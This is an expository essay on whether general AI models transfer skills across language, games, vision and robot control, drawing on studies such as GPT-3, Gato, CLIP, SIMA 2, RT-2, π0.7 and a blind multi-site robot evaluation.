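Clark and colleagues also checked whether Aristo was still guessing. They ran it on exams from 2017 to 2019, which had not been available when the project began, and it averaged 93.3% on the eighth-grade ones. A version that saw only the answer options got 38% right, so the options alone could not explain Aristo's score. When they added four wrong options to each question, chosen to fool Aristo, and retrained it, its score fell by about 10 points.

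They then gave it altered and artificial questions it had not trained on. It scored 94% on questions containing "not". When they reversed a key word, such as changing "negative" to "positive", it got both versions right 67% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 6%, worse than guessing, on counting how many objects a person was holding. One of its ordinary mistakes was to choose 365 days over 30 days for how long the Moon takes to go round the Earth, even though it had found several sentences giving 27.3 days. This pattern fits neither pure word-matching nor the understanding that Etzioni had in mind.

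GPT-3, published about eight months after that exam result, would have failed the exam. Without fine-tuning or search, it got 51.5% on the harder set of American school science questions and about 70% on the easier one, while the best specialized systems got 78.5% and 92.0%.

The reading test followed the same pattern at first. By 2020, specialist systems scored 90% or more on the RACE reading exams, while GPT-3 scored 47% at high-school level and 58% at middle-school level. But those exams use short passages, and GPT-3 could not have read most whole chapters because it could take in only 1,400 words. Later general models can take in far longer texts, and answering questions about a chapter is now a common use for them, though they still make mistakes. General models were the first to do what Etzioni had described, and they could do it with a book that nobody had chosen beforehand.

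### From examples to instructions and written reasoning

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it only continued text. When Brown and colleagues gave it a headline and asked for a news article, it often treated the headline as a tweet and wrote replies to it. Putting three real articles before the headline fixed this. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that the training objective weights every token equally, although some tokens matter far more than others. They expected progress from learning people's goals, from reinforcement learning and from adding images.

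In instruction training, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on written requests paired with good answers, and often then train it on people's preferences between answers. The main effect is that users can make a plain request where they once needed a page of examples. This widens the range of tasks that ordinary users can do with the model, though much of the underlying skill must already come from pretraining, since there are so few fine-tuning examples by comparison.

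Prompting models to write out their reasoning improved results further. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that has since been updated, describes two findings from 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues included the steps between question and answer in a prompt's examples, and models became much better at mathematical and common-sense problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got decent results with no examples at all by adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

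Arithmetic shows why writing out intermediate steps helps. GPT-3 got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right, because it had to produce each answer at once. A model that first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282 has turned 47 × 36 into two easier multiplications and an addition, and it can use each line it writes to work out the next. Developers can then use reinforcement learning to reward written reasoning that leads to right answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

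This training relies heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The argument about generality depends a good deal on whether it also makes a model better in fields like law and history, where answers can't be checked this way. If the gains were limited to checkable fields, reasoning models would combine specialist skill in those fields with broad but weaker ability elsewhere.

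*RL's Razor* provides a small piece of evidence for that possibility, because reinforcement learning on mathematics did not noticeably improve the small model's other skills. However, Shenfeld and colleagues were testing for forgetting, and most of their tests of other skills may not have needed long reasoning.

The jump in o3's score on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 suggests that some reasoning skill does transfer to other tasks. The puzzles contain no school mathematics or code, so a general habit of trying a rule, checking it and trying another seems to have carried over. How much carried over is uncertain, because training on similar puzzles may also have helped. A released model's scores can't show which explanation is right, because companies train on many kinds of problem and rarely publish the list. To measure transfer cleanly, researchers would need to train one of two copies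 of a base model to reason on mathematics alone, then test both in fields where neither had practised.

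## Can one network cover images, games and control?

GPT-3 received every task as text, whereas AlphaGo and the Atari player worked with boards and screens. The evidence from language models therefore left open whether seeing, playing and moving would each need a separate network. Researchers had begun to test this before GPT-3 by training one network on many games.

### Thirty levels and fifty-seven games

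In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained two networks, one for the 57 Atari games and one for the 30 three-dimensional levels, although Quanta Magazine presented DeepMind's IMPALA as one system.

Their main obstacle was speed, because earlier methods could need a billion frames and several days to learn a single game. IMPALA ran many copies of the network at once, each playing one of the games, and sent recordings of their play to a central program that adjusted the weights. By the time a recording arrived, the central network had already changed a little. The program therefore counted each recorded action by the factor

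min(1, π / μ)

where μ is the probability that the copy gave to the action and π is the probability that the current network gives it. If the copy pressed a button with probability 0.5 and the current network would press it with probability 0.1, the action counts for a fifth. On a maze level where the corrected method scored 229, the same method without the correction scored 95.

The researchers scored each level as

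(s − r) / (h − r)

where s is the network's score, r is the score of random play and h is a person's score, with a cap at 100%. The network that learned all 30 levels together averaged 49.4%, and 30 separate networks of the same design averaged 44.5%. Automatic tuning of the training settings, which only the joint network received, accounts for part of that lead. Without the tuning it scored 46.5%. Still, one network with 1.6 million weights did slightly better than 30 networks with about 48 million between them.

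The joint network beat the separate ones on 19 levels, lost on eight and tied on three. It gained most on the four levels with written instructions, which all use words and objects, so practice at one could help with the others. On one of these levels, the player has to pick the object that a phrase describes. The joint network scored 593 there, compared with 325 for the separate network and 390 for a person. On a level with one large map that never changes, the score fell from 34.7 to 12.2, and knowing that map doesn't help on any other level.

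The Atari games have less in common, and the joint network did much worse on them. Its mean score was 177% of a person's, against 958% for separate networks of the same design, and its median was 59.7%. It did better than the separate networks at some games, scoring 971 against 0 at the racing game Enduro and 2,744 against 318 at Frostbite. Practice at other games may have helped, but the joint network's settings were again tuned automatically, while the separate networks all used one fixed group of settings.

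### Turning everything into tokens

IMPALA's networks handled one kind of input and one kind of output. DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained on 604 tasks, also had to write sentences, caption photographs and move robot arms. Gato is a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights that predicts the next token, as GPT-3 does. The difference lies in what the researchers turned into tokens:

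- **Text** becomes pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- **A picture** becomes a row of squares, each 16 by 16 pixels, in the order in which people read a page.
- **A button press** becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- **A joint's position or force** becomes one of 1,024 equal steps between −1 and 1, plus 32,000. A force of 0.5 falls in step 768, so its token is 32,768.

A moment of play is then a run of tokens for what the player sees, a separator, and the tokens for the action. The next moment follows in the same way. The training program minimises

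−Σ m · log p

where p is the probability that Gato gave to the token that came next, and m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learned to predict what to write or do next, but not what it would see next. In a game, a program reads the predicted action tokens, presses the buttons and adds the new screen to the sequence.

Gato's input doesn't name the task, so in tests the researchers usually began the sequence with a recording of a successful attempt, as they had done for a quarter of the training sequences. The recordings for control tasks came mostly from specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own environment. Gato learned games by imitating specialists rather than by trial and error. The researchers found that training worked best when they kept only attempts that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score.

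### Gato's scores

Reed and colleagues scored each control task on a scale where random play was 0% and the specialist's performance was 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games and, with the same weights, stacked blocks with a real robot arm about as well as a network trained only for that. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

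To measure how much this breadth reduced performance, the researchers trained a network of the same size only on 51 Atari games. It beat the average person at 44 of them, and the training recordings for the other seven contained no play better than a person's. A much smaller network, with 79 million weights, succeeded 96.6% of the time on 50 simulated robot-arm tasks after training only on those. The researchers had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. Larger versions did better after the same amount of training, which suggests that part of the gap came from Gato's small size.

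### Four tasks held back

All these results are for tasks Gato had trained on. For a harder test, Reed and colleagues removed all data for four tasks before training. They pretrained copies of a 364-million-weight version in different ways, then fine-tuned each copy on a limited number of demonstrations of one of the four tasks. The table compares each kind of pretraining with starting from random weights.

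| Task held back | Pretraining on similar tasks | On text and pictures only | On everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Helped | No benefit | Helped most |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Helped | Did harm | Helped most, by a small margin |
| Collecting apples in a three-dimensional level | Nearly reached the top score | Helped | No further gain |
| Atari Boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

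In Boxing, the copy that started from random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained copies. The researchers suspected that the game looked too different from the other data. They also used visual similarity to explain the result on the apple level, which looks fairly natural, so captioned photographs could have helped the network interpret it.

GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, but Gato did not learn new control tasks this way. In early trials on new environments, it did about as well without a demonstration in the prompt as with one. Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, and one screen could use more than 100 of them, so a prompt might show just a few moments of play.

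### Many skills side by side?

A sceptic could conclude that Gato was a large collection of narrow systems in one network. Gato had more weights than 604 networks the size of IMPALA's combined, one for each of its tasks, so it could have learned the tasks without sharing anything between them. Chollet's complaint that enough training data can produce skill without much ability to generalise also applies, because Gato learned most of its control tasks by copying specialists that had already mastered them.

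Reed and colleagues plotted Gato's internal activity on 11 tasks in two dimensions. Each task formed a cluster, with similar tasks close together, and a pole-swinging task held out of training appeared beside a related one. The clusters do little to show whether Gato shares skills between tasks, because a network must distinguish its tasks whether or not it shares skills, so it would form clusters in either case.

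The held-back tasks are better evidence, and they suggest that skills transfer to a limited extent. Pretraining on everything beat pretraining on similar tasks in two cases out of four, which would not happen if skills learned on one kind of task were no use on another. But most of the benefit came from pretraining on tasks similar to the new one. The researchers expected larger networks and broader data to help more. They also hoped that language would give very different bodies and games something in common, which would require a network to connect words with what it sees.

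### Matching pictures with captions

OpenAI had already made that connection on a large scale with CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how its researchers collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another turns a caption into a list of the same length, and a simple calculation gives a score for how well the two lists agree. During training, the program takes a batch of pictures and captions and calculates, for each picture, the probability that caption j belongs to it:

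p(j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Here sⱼ is the score for caption j, and the sum runs over every caption in the batch. If a picture scores 3 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with two others, the right caption gets a probability of 0.84. Training pushes this probability towards 1, and does the same when matching each caption to the pictures.

Anyone can then label a photograph by writing possible captions, such as "a photo of a kite" and "a photo of a truck", and taking the one with the highest score. Adding a label to CLIP requires only typing another caption, while an ImageNet classifier needs more training. The researchers tested CLIP in this way on more than 30 collections of images. They also tried a network that learned to write captions, but it was much less efficient at learning to label.

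CLIP was much more robust than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. This bears on Marcus's argument that networks break down on inputs unlike their training examples, because the classifiers' weakness came partly from training on one collection of images with one list of labels. But CLIP trained on far more varied pictures, so many test pictures were closer to its training examples than to those of an ImageNet classifier.

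CLIP can only choose among captions it is given. Later models, including Google's Gemini, take images, sound and video along with text and write their own answers. Gato was an early step toward this in 2022, with uneven results. For one photograph, it wrote a caption about a man biting a kite on a construction site and another about a parked truck with a kite painted on it.

Current models can do several of the things that Brooks found missing in the network that labelled the baby photograph. They can describe the scene, answer questions about it and locate the baby in the picture. Specialist vision systems are still a useful comparison for judging how accurately they do this. Brooks also complained that the label was no help to a robot that had to reach for the baby. A correct description does not meet that objection, but an agent that has to find an object and walk up to it comes closer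 to doing so.

### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built for video games. The agent is based on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. It receives an instruction and the game's screen, but no other information from the game, and writes text in a fixed format that a program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning and talk to the user.

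Most of its training data were recordings of people playing, some with one person giving instructions and another carrying them out. The researchers mixed these with some of Gemini's original pretraining data to preserve its earlier abilities, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check for success. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

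Before the training, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in those ten environments and the more capable Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Skill with words and pictures was not enough to use a keyboard and mouse well without training. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 does not contradict this, because those games are simple grids that wait for the player to move.

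SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players in the games it had trained on. It was still weak at fighting, had trouble with long tasks, and could remember only a short stretch of play.

DeepMind then tried SIMA 2 in games it had not been trained to play. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 had managed only two of 50 kinds of task, digging up dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up nearby objects, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. ASKA is the cleaner test because it came out only in June 2024, while the web has a lot of text and pictures about Minecraft.

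For comparison, people who had never played these games succeeded on about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. DeepMind wrote that SIMA 2 was approaching this level but warned against reading much into the comparison. People learned the controls and layout within two or three tasks, so the figures cover only their first attempts and leave out the rapid learning that Chollet wanted to measure.

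### Instructions that nobody trained it on

SIMA 2's responses to unusual instructions are better evidence against the idea of separate skills. Its gameplay training was entirely in English, yet it also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese. It chopped down a tree when given axe and tree emoji. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that this meant the red house down the street and walked there.

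No gameplay example had connected a French sentence with a key press. The network had to combine French learned from Gemini's training text with playing skills learned from the recordings, which Bundy's Big Switch could not have done. DeepMind presented these cases as demonstrations and gave no success rates, so they show that the combination can work but not how reliably.

The benefit ran mainly in one direction. After its game training, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original model on a mathematics competition, 19.5% lower on hard science questions and 8.4% lower on programming. DeepMind called this a minor regression, but that understates a loss of almost a fifth in science.

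SIMA 2 could also improve without human examples. One Gemini model set it tasks in ASKA, another scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and the researchers trained it on the scored attempts. At first it reached the passing mark of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks. It eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than people who had played for hours. A Gemini model gave all these scores, though DeepMind had adjusted its instructions so that its scores would agree with human preferences. The same kind of training in computer-generated city scenes also improved SIMA 2's performance on most tasks in natural scenes.

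### Learning to play from videos

SIMA 2 depended on people playing games for the researchers. Reed and colleagues had already pointed out that the web has a great deal of video but no comparable collection of recorded actions. A video shows what happened on the screen but not which buttons the player pressed.

Two recent projects recover players' missing actions from gameplay video. *NitroGen* (2026) extracts them automatically from 40,000 hours of public videos, covering more than 1,000 games, and trains a network to imitate the players. On games outside its training, its success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of a network trained from scratch. A rise from 25% to 38%, for example, would be a gain of that size. *D2E* (2025), which aims to transfer skills from desktop games to robots, uses a network that infers key presses from the screen. On the shooting game Battlefield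 6, which it had not trained on, the network got 63% of key presses right, about as many as a network trained on that game.

*Game-TARS* (2025) reports good results in unfamiliar browser games, the shooting game Doom and a navigation simulator. Its researchers paused the browser games while the model chose each action, and they reported the best of five runs. These results are reasonable evidence that the model could work out what to do, but weak evidence that it could play at normal speed or succeed on a typical attempt.

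### What has changed since Gato

Gato needed demonstrations and further training to learn a new task, and its pretraining gave it no advantage at Boxing. SIMA 2 could attempt new games from a written instruction without further training. The most obvious reason is that SIMA 2 began as a general model with broad knowledge of language and images, whereas about 85% of Gato's training sequences came from control tasks. But the two systems also differ in size, data and training method, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

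The tests also differed in how much the new games resembled the training tasks. ASKA and Minecraft are much like SIMA 2's training games, since in all of them the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights. Boxing was much less like Gato's other tasks. DeepMind also took SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool, but a person gave it instructions along the way.

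The newest general models also build games. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of a browser shooting game from a single prompt, in about eight hours and without human feedback. They also warn that two systems do not demonstrate transfer just because they are built on the same pretrained model. A model may have learned to write games from code and to play them from a different source.

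### An experiment on transfer between domains

Gato's test on held-out tasks is still the best model for an experiment, but closely similar tasks in the training data helped with three of the four. A stronger test would use a kind of task absent from the training data, such as controlling a newly invented machine in a simulator, with physics that no text on the web describes.

Researchers would start with one pretrained language model and make several copies. One would train further on text, one on pictures, one on games and one on a mixture of all three, with the same amount of computing for each. Another copy would train on games whose screens had been scrambled, to check whether extra training of any kind has the same effect. All of the copies would then learn to control the new machine, and the researchers would count the attempts that each needed to reach a set score. Their measure could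 be

transfer = attempts after more text / attempts after the other training

If the copy trained on more text needed 400 attempts and the one trained on games needed 100, transfer would be 400 / 100 = 4. A result close to 1 for every copy would mean that the network had learned its skills separately, without one helping with another. If the copy trained on a mixture did better than those given any single kind of training, the network would be combining what it had learned from different domains.

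The researchers should also test the reverse, whether training on games or pictures improves answers to written questions about space and movement. SIMA 2's lower scores in mathematics and science do not show whether it does, because those tests have little to do with what a player learns in a game.

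## Can general models run robots?

The physical world is the hardest case for a single broad model, partly because a real robot can't fail thousands of times without consequences, as a network learning in a simulator can.

Robot training data are scarce. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) described RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot model that learned its movements from demonstrations people had recorded with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. They started from image-and-text models that had learned mostly from about a billion captioned pictures, and they thought robot data were unlikely to reach that scale soon.

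Simulators help less in robotics than in Go because they differ from reality in how sensors behave, how objects move and how things look. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore regard physical trials as essential in *RoboColosseum*, a large test of robot models. Contact is especially difficult because a towel can crumple in countless ways and a camera cannot record how hard a finger presses.

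Mistakes also have worse consequences. During that test, evaluators stopped one model after a single attempt at a drawer and another after nine attempts at a microwave, because continuing was unsafe. Small errors add up. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step job only about 60% of the time.

### From a picture to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a pretrained model that reads images and text and writes text, then train it further to write movements. RT-2 works like this:

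1. The robot's camera takes a picture, which the network converts into tokens.
2. A program puts the instruction into a question, such as what action the robot should take to pick up the apple.
3. The network writes eight whole numbers. The first is for signalling that the task is finished. The next three give the distance the hand should move in each direction, three more give its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens.
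4. A program converts the numbers into a movement and the robot makes it. The camera then takes a new picture and the cycle repeats.

Each number except the first stands for one of 256 equal bins. Suppose the hand can move up to 10 cm either way along a line. That 20 cm range gives bins of about 0.8 mm, and if b is the bin number, counted from 0 to 255, the middle of the bin is

movement = −10 + 20 · (b + 0.5) / 256 cm

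One of the paper's examples is the string 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. With the range assumed here, the second, third and fourth numbers move the hand 0.4 mm forwards along the first axis, 2.7 mm backwards along the second and 6.6 mm forwards along the third.

Like Gato, the network learns these numbers as ordinary tokens. When it controls a robot, a program restricts its output to tokens that stand for movements.

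The method is slow. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion weights, ran in a data centre and sent the robot one to three commands a second. At three commands a second, a cup that slips from the gripper can fall about half a metre before the next command arrives.

The US start-up Physical Intelligence generates movements differently. Its π0.7 model joins a language model with four billion weights to a smaller network of 860 million that produces the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The π0 line uses a technique called flow matching. In training, a program mixes a recorded movement a with a random one ε,

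x = (1 − t) · ε + t · a

where t lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the random movement to the recorded one. To control a robot, the network starts from a random movement and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts.

For example, if the recorded position of one joint is 4 and the random value is −2, the halfway mixture is 1 and the right prediction is 6, the difference between the two values. Ten steps of 0.6 then lead from −2 to 4. The real network does this for every joint and for a short stretch of time at once, which produces a smooth path.

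Bins let developers reuse a language model without changing its design, and use every weight for both words and movements. But the network has to produce the numbers one at a time, whereas a network that generates a whole stretch of movement at once can keep the robot moving while it computes the next stretch. Rounding is probably a minor issue, because Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to about 1–3 cm, which is more than ten times the width of a bin in the example.

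### What RT-2 took from the web

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1 in about 6,000 trials. RT-1 is an earlier model with 35 million weights, trained on the same robot data but without RT-2's pretraining on the web. The two did about equally well on instructions from the robot data, at 91% and 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%.

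The researchers also tested instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data. The robot had to move a banana to the number equal to two plus one, put an apple by the cup of the same colour, or follow an order in Spanish. RT-2 succeeded on 60% of these tasks, compared with 17% for RT-1.

RT-2 is over a thousand times larger, but size alone does not explain the gap. A version with five billion weights, trained from random values, succeeded only 9% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, while the same network with pretraining reached 42%. This is transfer in the strict sense, because knowledge from web pages and photographs improved the control of a robot arm. Mixing the old web data into the robot training raised the largest model's success rate from 52% to 63%, another example of mixing as a remedy for forgetting.

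RT-2 learned from the web what to reach for, but not any new movements. Its skill in handling things still came from the robot demonstrations, and it was poor at picking things up by the handle, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. In a table-top test, it went to the right object, a pen, but pushed it so that it rolled off the table. DeepMind tested its own model, although for the unusual instructions it ran the competing models one after another under the same conditions.

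### Many robots, and homes the model had not seen

If movement data has to come from robots, laboratories can at least pool their recordings. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined more than a million recorded attempts from 22 kinds of robot, in a collaboration of 21 institutions. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models trained on the pooled data did better because skills carried over between robots. This is useful evidence of transfer because the robots have different joints and grippers. The collection is still small. If an average attempt lasts 20 seconds, a million attempts come to about 5,600 hours, compared with the 40,000 hours of game video used to train *NitroGen*.

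Physical Intelligence trained a model, π0.5, on web data and data from several robots, then tested it in three kitchens and three bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. People gave the robot a broad order, such as putting the dishes in the sink, and the model broke it into steps, such as picking up a cup. *π0.5* (2025) reports consistent success on a variety of tasks in each home, measured on dishes, laundry and putting things in a drawer. The company chose the tasks and ran the trials itself.

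Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model dealt with slowness by splitting the work between two networks. A large one in a data centre interprets the scene, and a smaller one on the robot's own computer turns its output into movements. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the general model could do many short tasks straight away, but the researchers specialised it further for long tasks that needed fine handling.

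By 2026 developers claimed that this further training was becoming less necessary. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot with two heavy industrial arms that folded laundry even though the company had no recordings of that robot folding anything. It succeeded about as often as expert operators did when they first tried the job on the same arms by remote control. The operators had an average of 375 hours of experience, mostly relevant to a different machine, so the comparison is sensible and the result is strong.

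The company also reported that one π0.7 model matched separate specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. However, π0.7 had trained on recordings made while those specialists were learning, so the specialists had to come first, as with Gato.

Gemini Robotics 2, which DeepMind announced in July 2026, controls whole humanoid robots, including a hand with 22 independent movements. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists DeepMind's own success rates. Apptronik's Apollo humanoid picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36%, and it closed a zip-lock bag 40% of the time. A robot with ordinary two-fingered grippers succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time.

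DeepMind said that the humanoid needed to be faster and that the company was still working towards human-level dexterity (ETV Bharat, *Gemini Robotics 2*, 2026). It announced a successor on 10 November, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents as more dexterous, more reliable and safer.

### A blind test at 124 sites

Developers choose the tasks, rooms and robots for their own trials, so independent tests are stronger evidence. *RoboArena* (2025) set a pattern for such tests. An evaluator picks a task using whatever objects are at hand, and two models attempt it in turn on the same robot, without anyone at the site knowing which is which. The lighting and objects are the same for both models, so the comparison is fair even though no laboratory could reproduce the scene.

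Nguyen and colleagues used this design on a larger scale between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Paid evaluators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. The comparisons covered five vision-language-action models that had trained on data from the type of robot in use but had not practised the particular task. They also covered three general models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which controlled the robots through a software interface.

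No system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category, from picking up and placing things to using tools. Success rates fell from 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. These rates are much lower than those developers report, partly because evaluators could propose any task they liked. The test did not include the newest robot models, π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2, so the results describe a slightly older generation of specialist controllers.

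In 901 comparisons between a general model and a robot model, the general model got further 394 times and the robot model 265 times, with 242 ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better than the robot models on average, while Grok 4.7 did worse. A critic who in 2016 expected every physical skill to need its own machine would not have predicted that models used mostly for text and code could run robots at all. Still, the general models were about as unreliable as the robot models.

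In a second part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned each of the five robot models on the same 100 demonstrations of a task. They recorded the demonstrations on the same robot and in the same place as the test, then gave each model 25 attempts. The table shows how often each model completed the task, averaged over five tasks per robot.

| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
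|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | 82.4% | 77.6% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Franka, a research arm | 42.4% | 84.0% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | 20.0% | 93.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the 100 demonstrations, π0.5 became reliable at most of the jobs on the two-armed robot, such as sweeping with a dustpan. Without them, it had ranked last of the five on the Franka arm and fourth on the two-armed robot. The two parts used different tasks, so the demonstrations may not explain the whole gain. Still, people had to rerun the training for each task, as they did with the Atari player, though pretraining meant that each rerun needed far less data than the millions of frames required for each Atari game.

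Success also varied widely by task. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder 88% of the time.

The study is blind but not fully independent. Several of its researchers had also worked on MolmoAct2, and two of the robots used training data from that project. This overlap may have favoured MolmoAct2 in the comparisons without task practice, where it did best of the five robot models. The overlap cannot explain the low scores, since MolmoAct2 also scored low.

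### Brooks on touch

Brooks had expected this kind of difficulty. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* criticised plans by Figure and Tesla to teach humanoid robots manual skills from video of people at work. He accepted that training on vast amounts of data had transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, and said the results had surprised him. But he thought those successes depended on engineers preparing the data before learning began.

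Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Convolution in image networks came from studies of vision in cats and monkeys, and language models start from pieces of written words. People have long recorded and transmitted sound, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way of recording touch and playing it back.

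Two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden show how much touch matters. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long. Each human fingertip has about 1,000 sensors that respond to light pressure. A robot that learns from video gets no information about touch, and people who demonstrate tasks by remote control feel little or no force from the robot's hand.

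Brooks also doubted that developers were training robots to learn the right thing. The robots' networks map sensor readings from one moment to an action. He thought a person lighting a match instead follows a plan, such as getting the match out, turning it and striking it, and uses touch to adjust each step. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

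His history of data preparation is less convincing than the match experiment. RT-2's image network cuts a picture into squares and has much less built-in knowledge of vision than the convolutional networks he described, and learning made up the difference. But the match experiment also shows that a person can light a match with numb fingertips, though slowly. The woman in the experiment could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her fingers, which a robot trained on video cannot do. No learning method can recover information that the data lack, so the dispute depends on how much a network can infer about force from visible effects, such as a sponge flattening or a bag stretching.

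Developers have answered mainly with demonstrations. Holson proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of fifteen household tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence announced that it had fine-tuned its latest model to solve a series of very difficult handling tasks, which it called a robot Olympics. The same month it reported that skills began to carry over from videos of people to robots as its models grew. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said in March that the gap was "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

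Brooks, Huang and Physical Intelligence all have money at stake. Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors, while Huang and Physical Intelligence sell to people who believe in general-purpose robots.

The developers' results address only part of Brooks's argument. They show that a robot can learn a set of hard tasks when fine-tuned on them, whereas Brooks was arguing about general dexterity learned from video. The laundry result is weak evidence against him, because he had quoted Holson's point that folding clothes needs neither strong wrists nor finely tuned touch. Gemini Robotics 2's light bulb results are more relevant. It succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing bulbs, which mostly takes grip and rotation, but only 36% of the time at screwing them in, which people do by feeling for the thread. The need for touch may explain the drop, but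 screwing in a bulb also requires a more exact starting position.

Something similar happened with a laptop in the blind test. After fine-tuning, MolmoAct2 got the lid at least nearly closed in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. A person would feel the lid meet the base during that last push.

Better data might resolve this without a new kind of learning. Brooks himself praised a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a robot hand attached to a glove. The wearer moves the robot hand's fingers while the device records what its touch sensors detect. But almost no such recordings exist yet, while video already exists in vast amounts.

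### The street and the omelette

Progress has differed between Etzioni's two examples of everyday physical skill. Driverless taxis now cross busy city streets, and Brooks, who is scornful of humanoid robots, said people had come to expect these taxis to drive in cities at a human level.

A self-driving car is still a single-task system, like Boss in 2007, even if it uses large learned networks. Driving suited a specialized system for several reasons. The car has one body and a few controls, mainly the steering, accelerator and brakes, compared with the 22 movements of a humanoid hand. Any car can record how its driver uses these controls, so driving data include the actions, which are missing from video of a hand. Most importantly, a good driver avoids contact with other objects, whereas tasks such as cooking require it.

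Etzioni was also talking about walking across. A humanoid that could do this would still need to carry things, such as shopping. In the blind test, no model got the Unitree G1 to complete any of its five tasks, which included carrying a box and putting a plate in a rack.

The nearest result to making an omelette is Physical Intelligence's attempt to cook a sweet potato, a task for which the company had not collected demonstrations. Asked only to load the potato into an air fryer, the π0.7 robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used these spoken instructions to fine-tune the part of the system that plans the steps, which could then produce the instructions itself.

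The training data contained two recordings of a robot pushing an air fryer's basket shut, along with some from a public collection, and all of these looked quite different from what the robot now did. So the model had combined fragments of experience with what it had learned from the web, rather than replaying a demonstration. However, an air fryer cooks food unattended in a closed compartment, whereas making an omelette requires watching the egg, judging when it has set and folding it without tearing it, all in limited time.

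Neither result comes from a system that can do both jobs, and Etzioni's point was about doing both. Developers also expect their current products to need a good deal of specialisation. When Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside customers in October 2026, it invited them to upload their own data and fine-tune the models.

### A test with a human at the controls

An experiment could separate three possible causes of failure: the model, its training data and the robot's body. Evaluators with no connection to any developer would visit a few hundred homes and choose ordinary tasks on the spot. One model, with one set of weights, would attempt them on several kinds of robot, with no demonstrations and no more coaching than a new housekeeper would get. A skilled operator would then attempt the same tasks by remote control of the same robots. For each robot, the measure would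 be

ratio = model's success rate / operator's success rate

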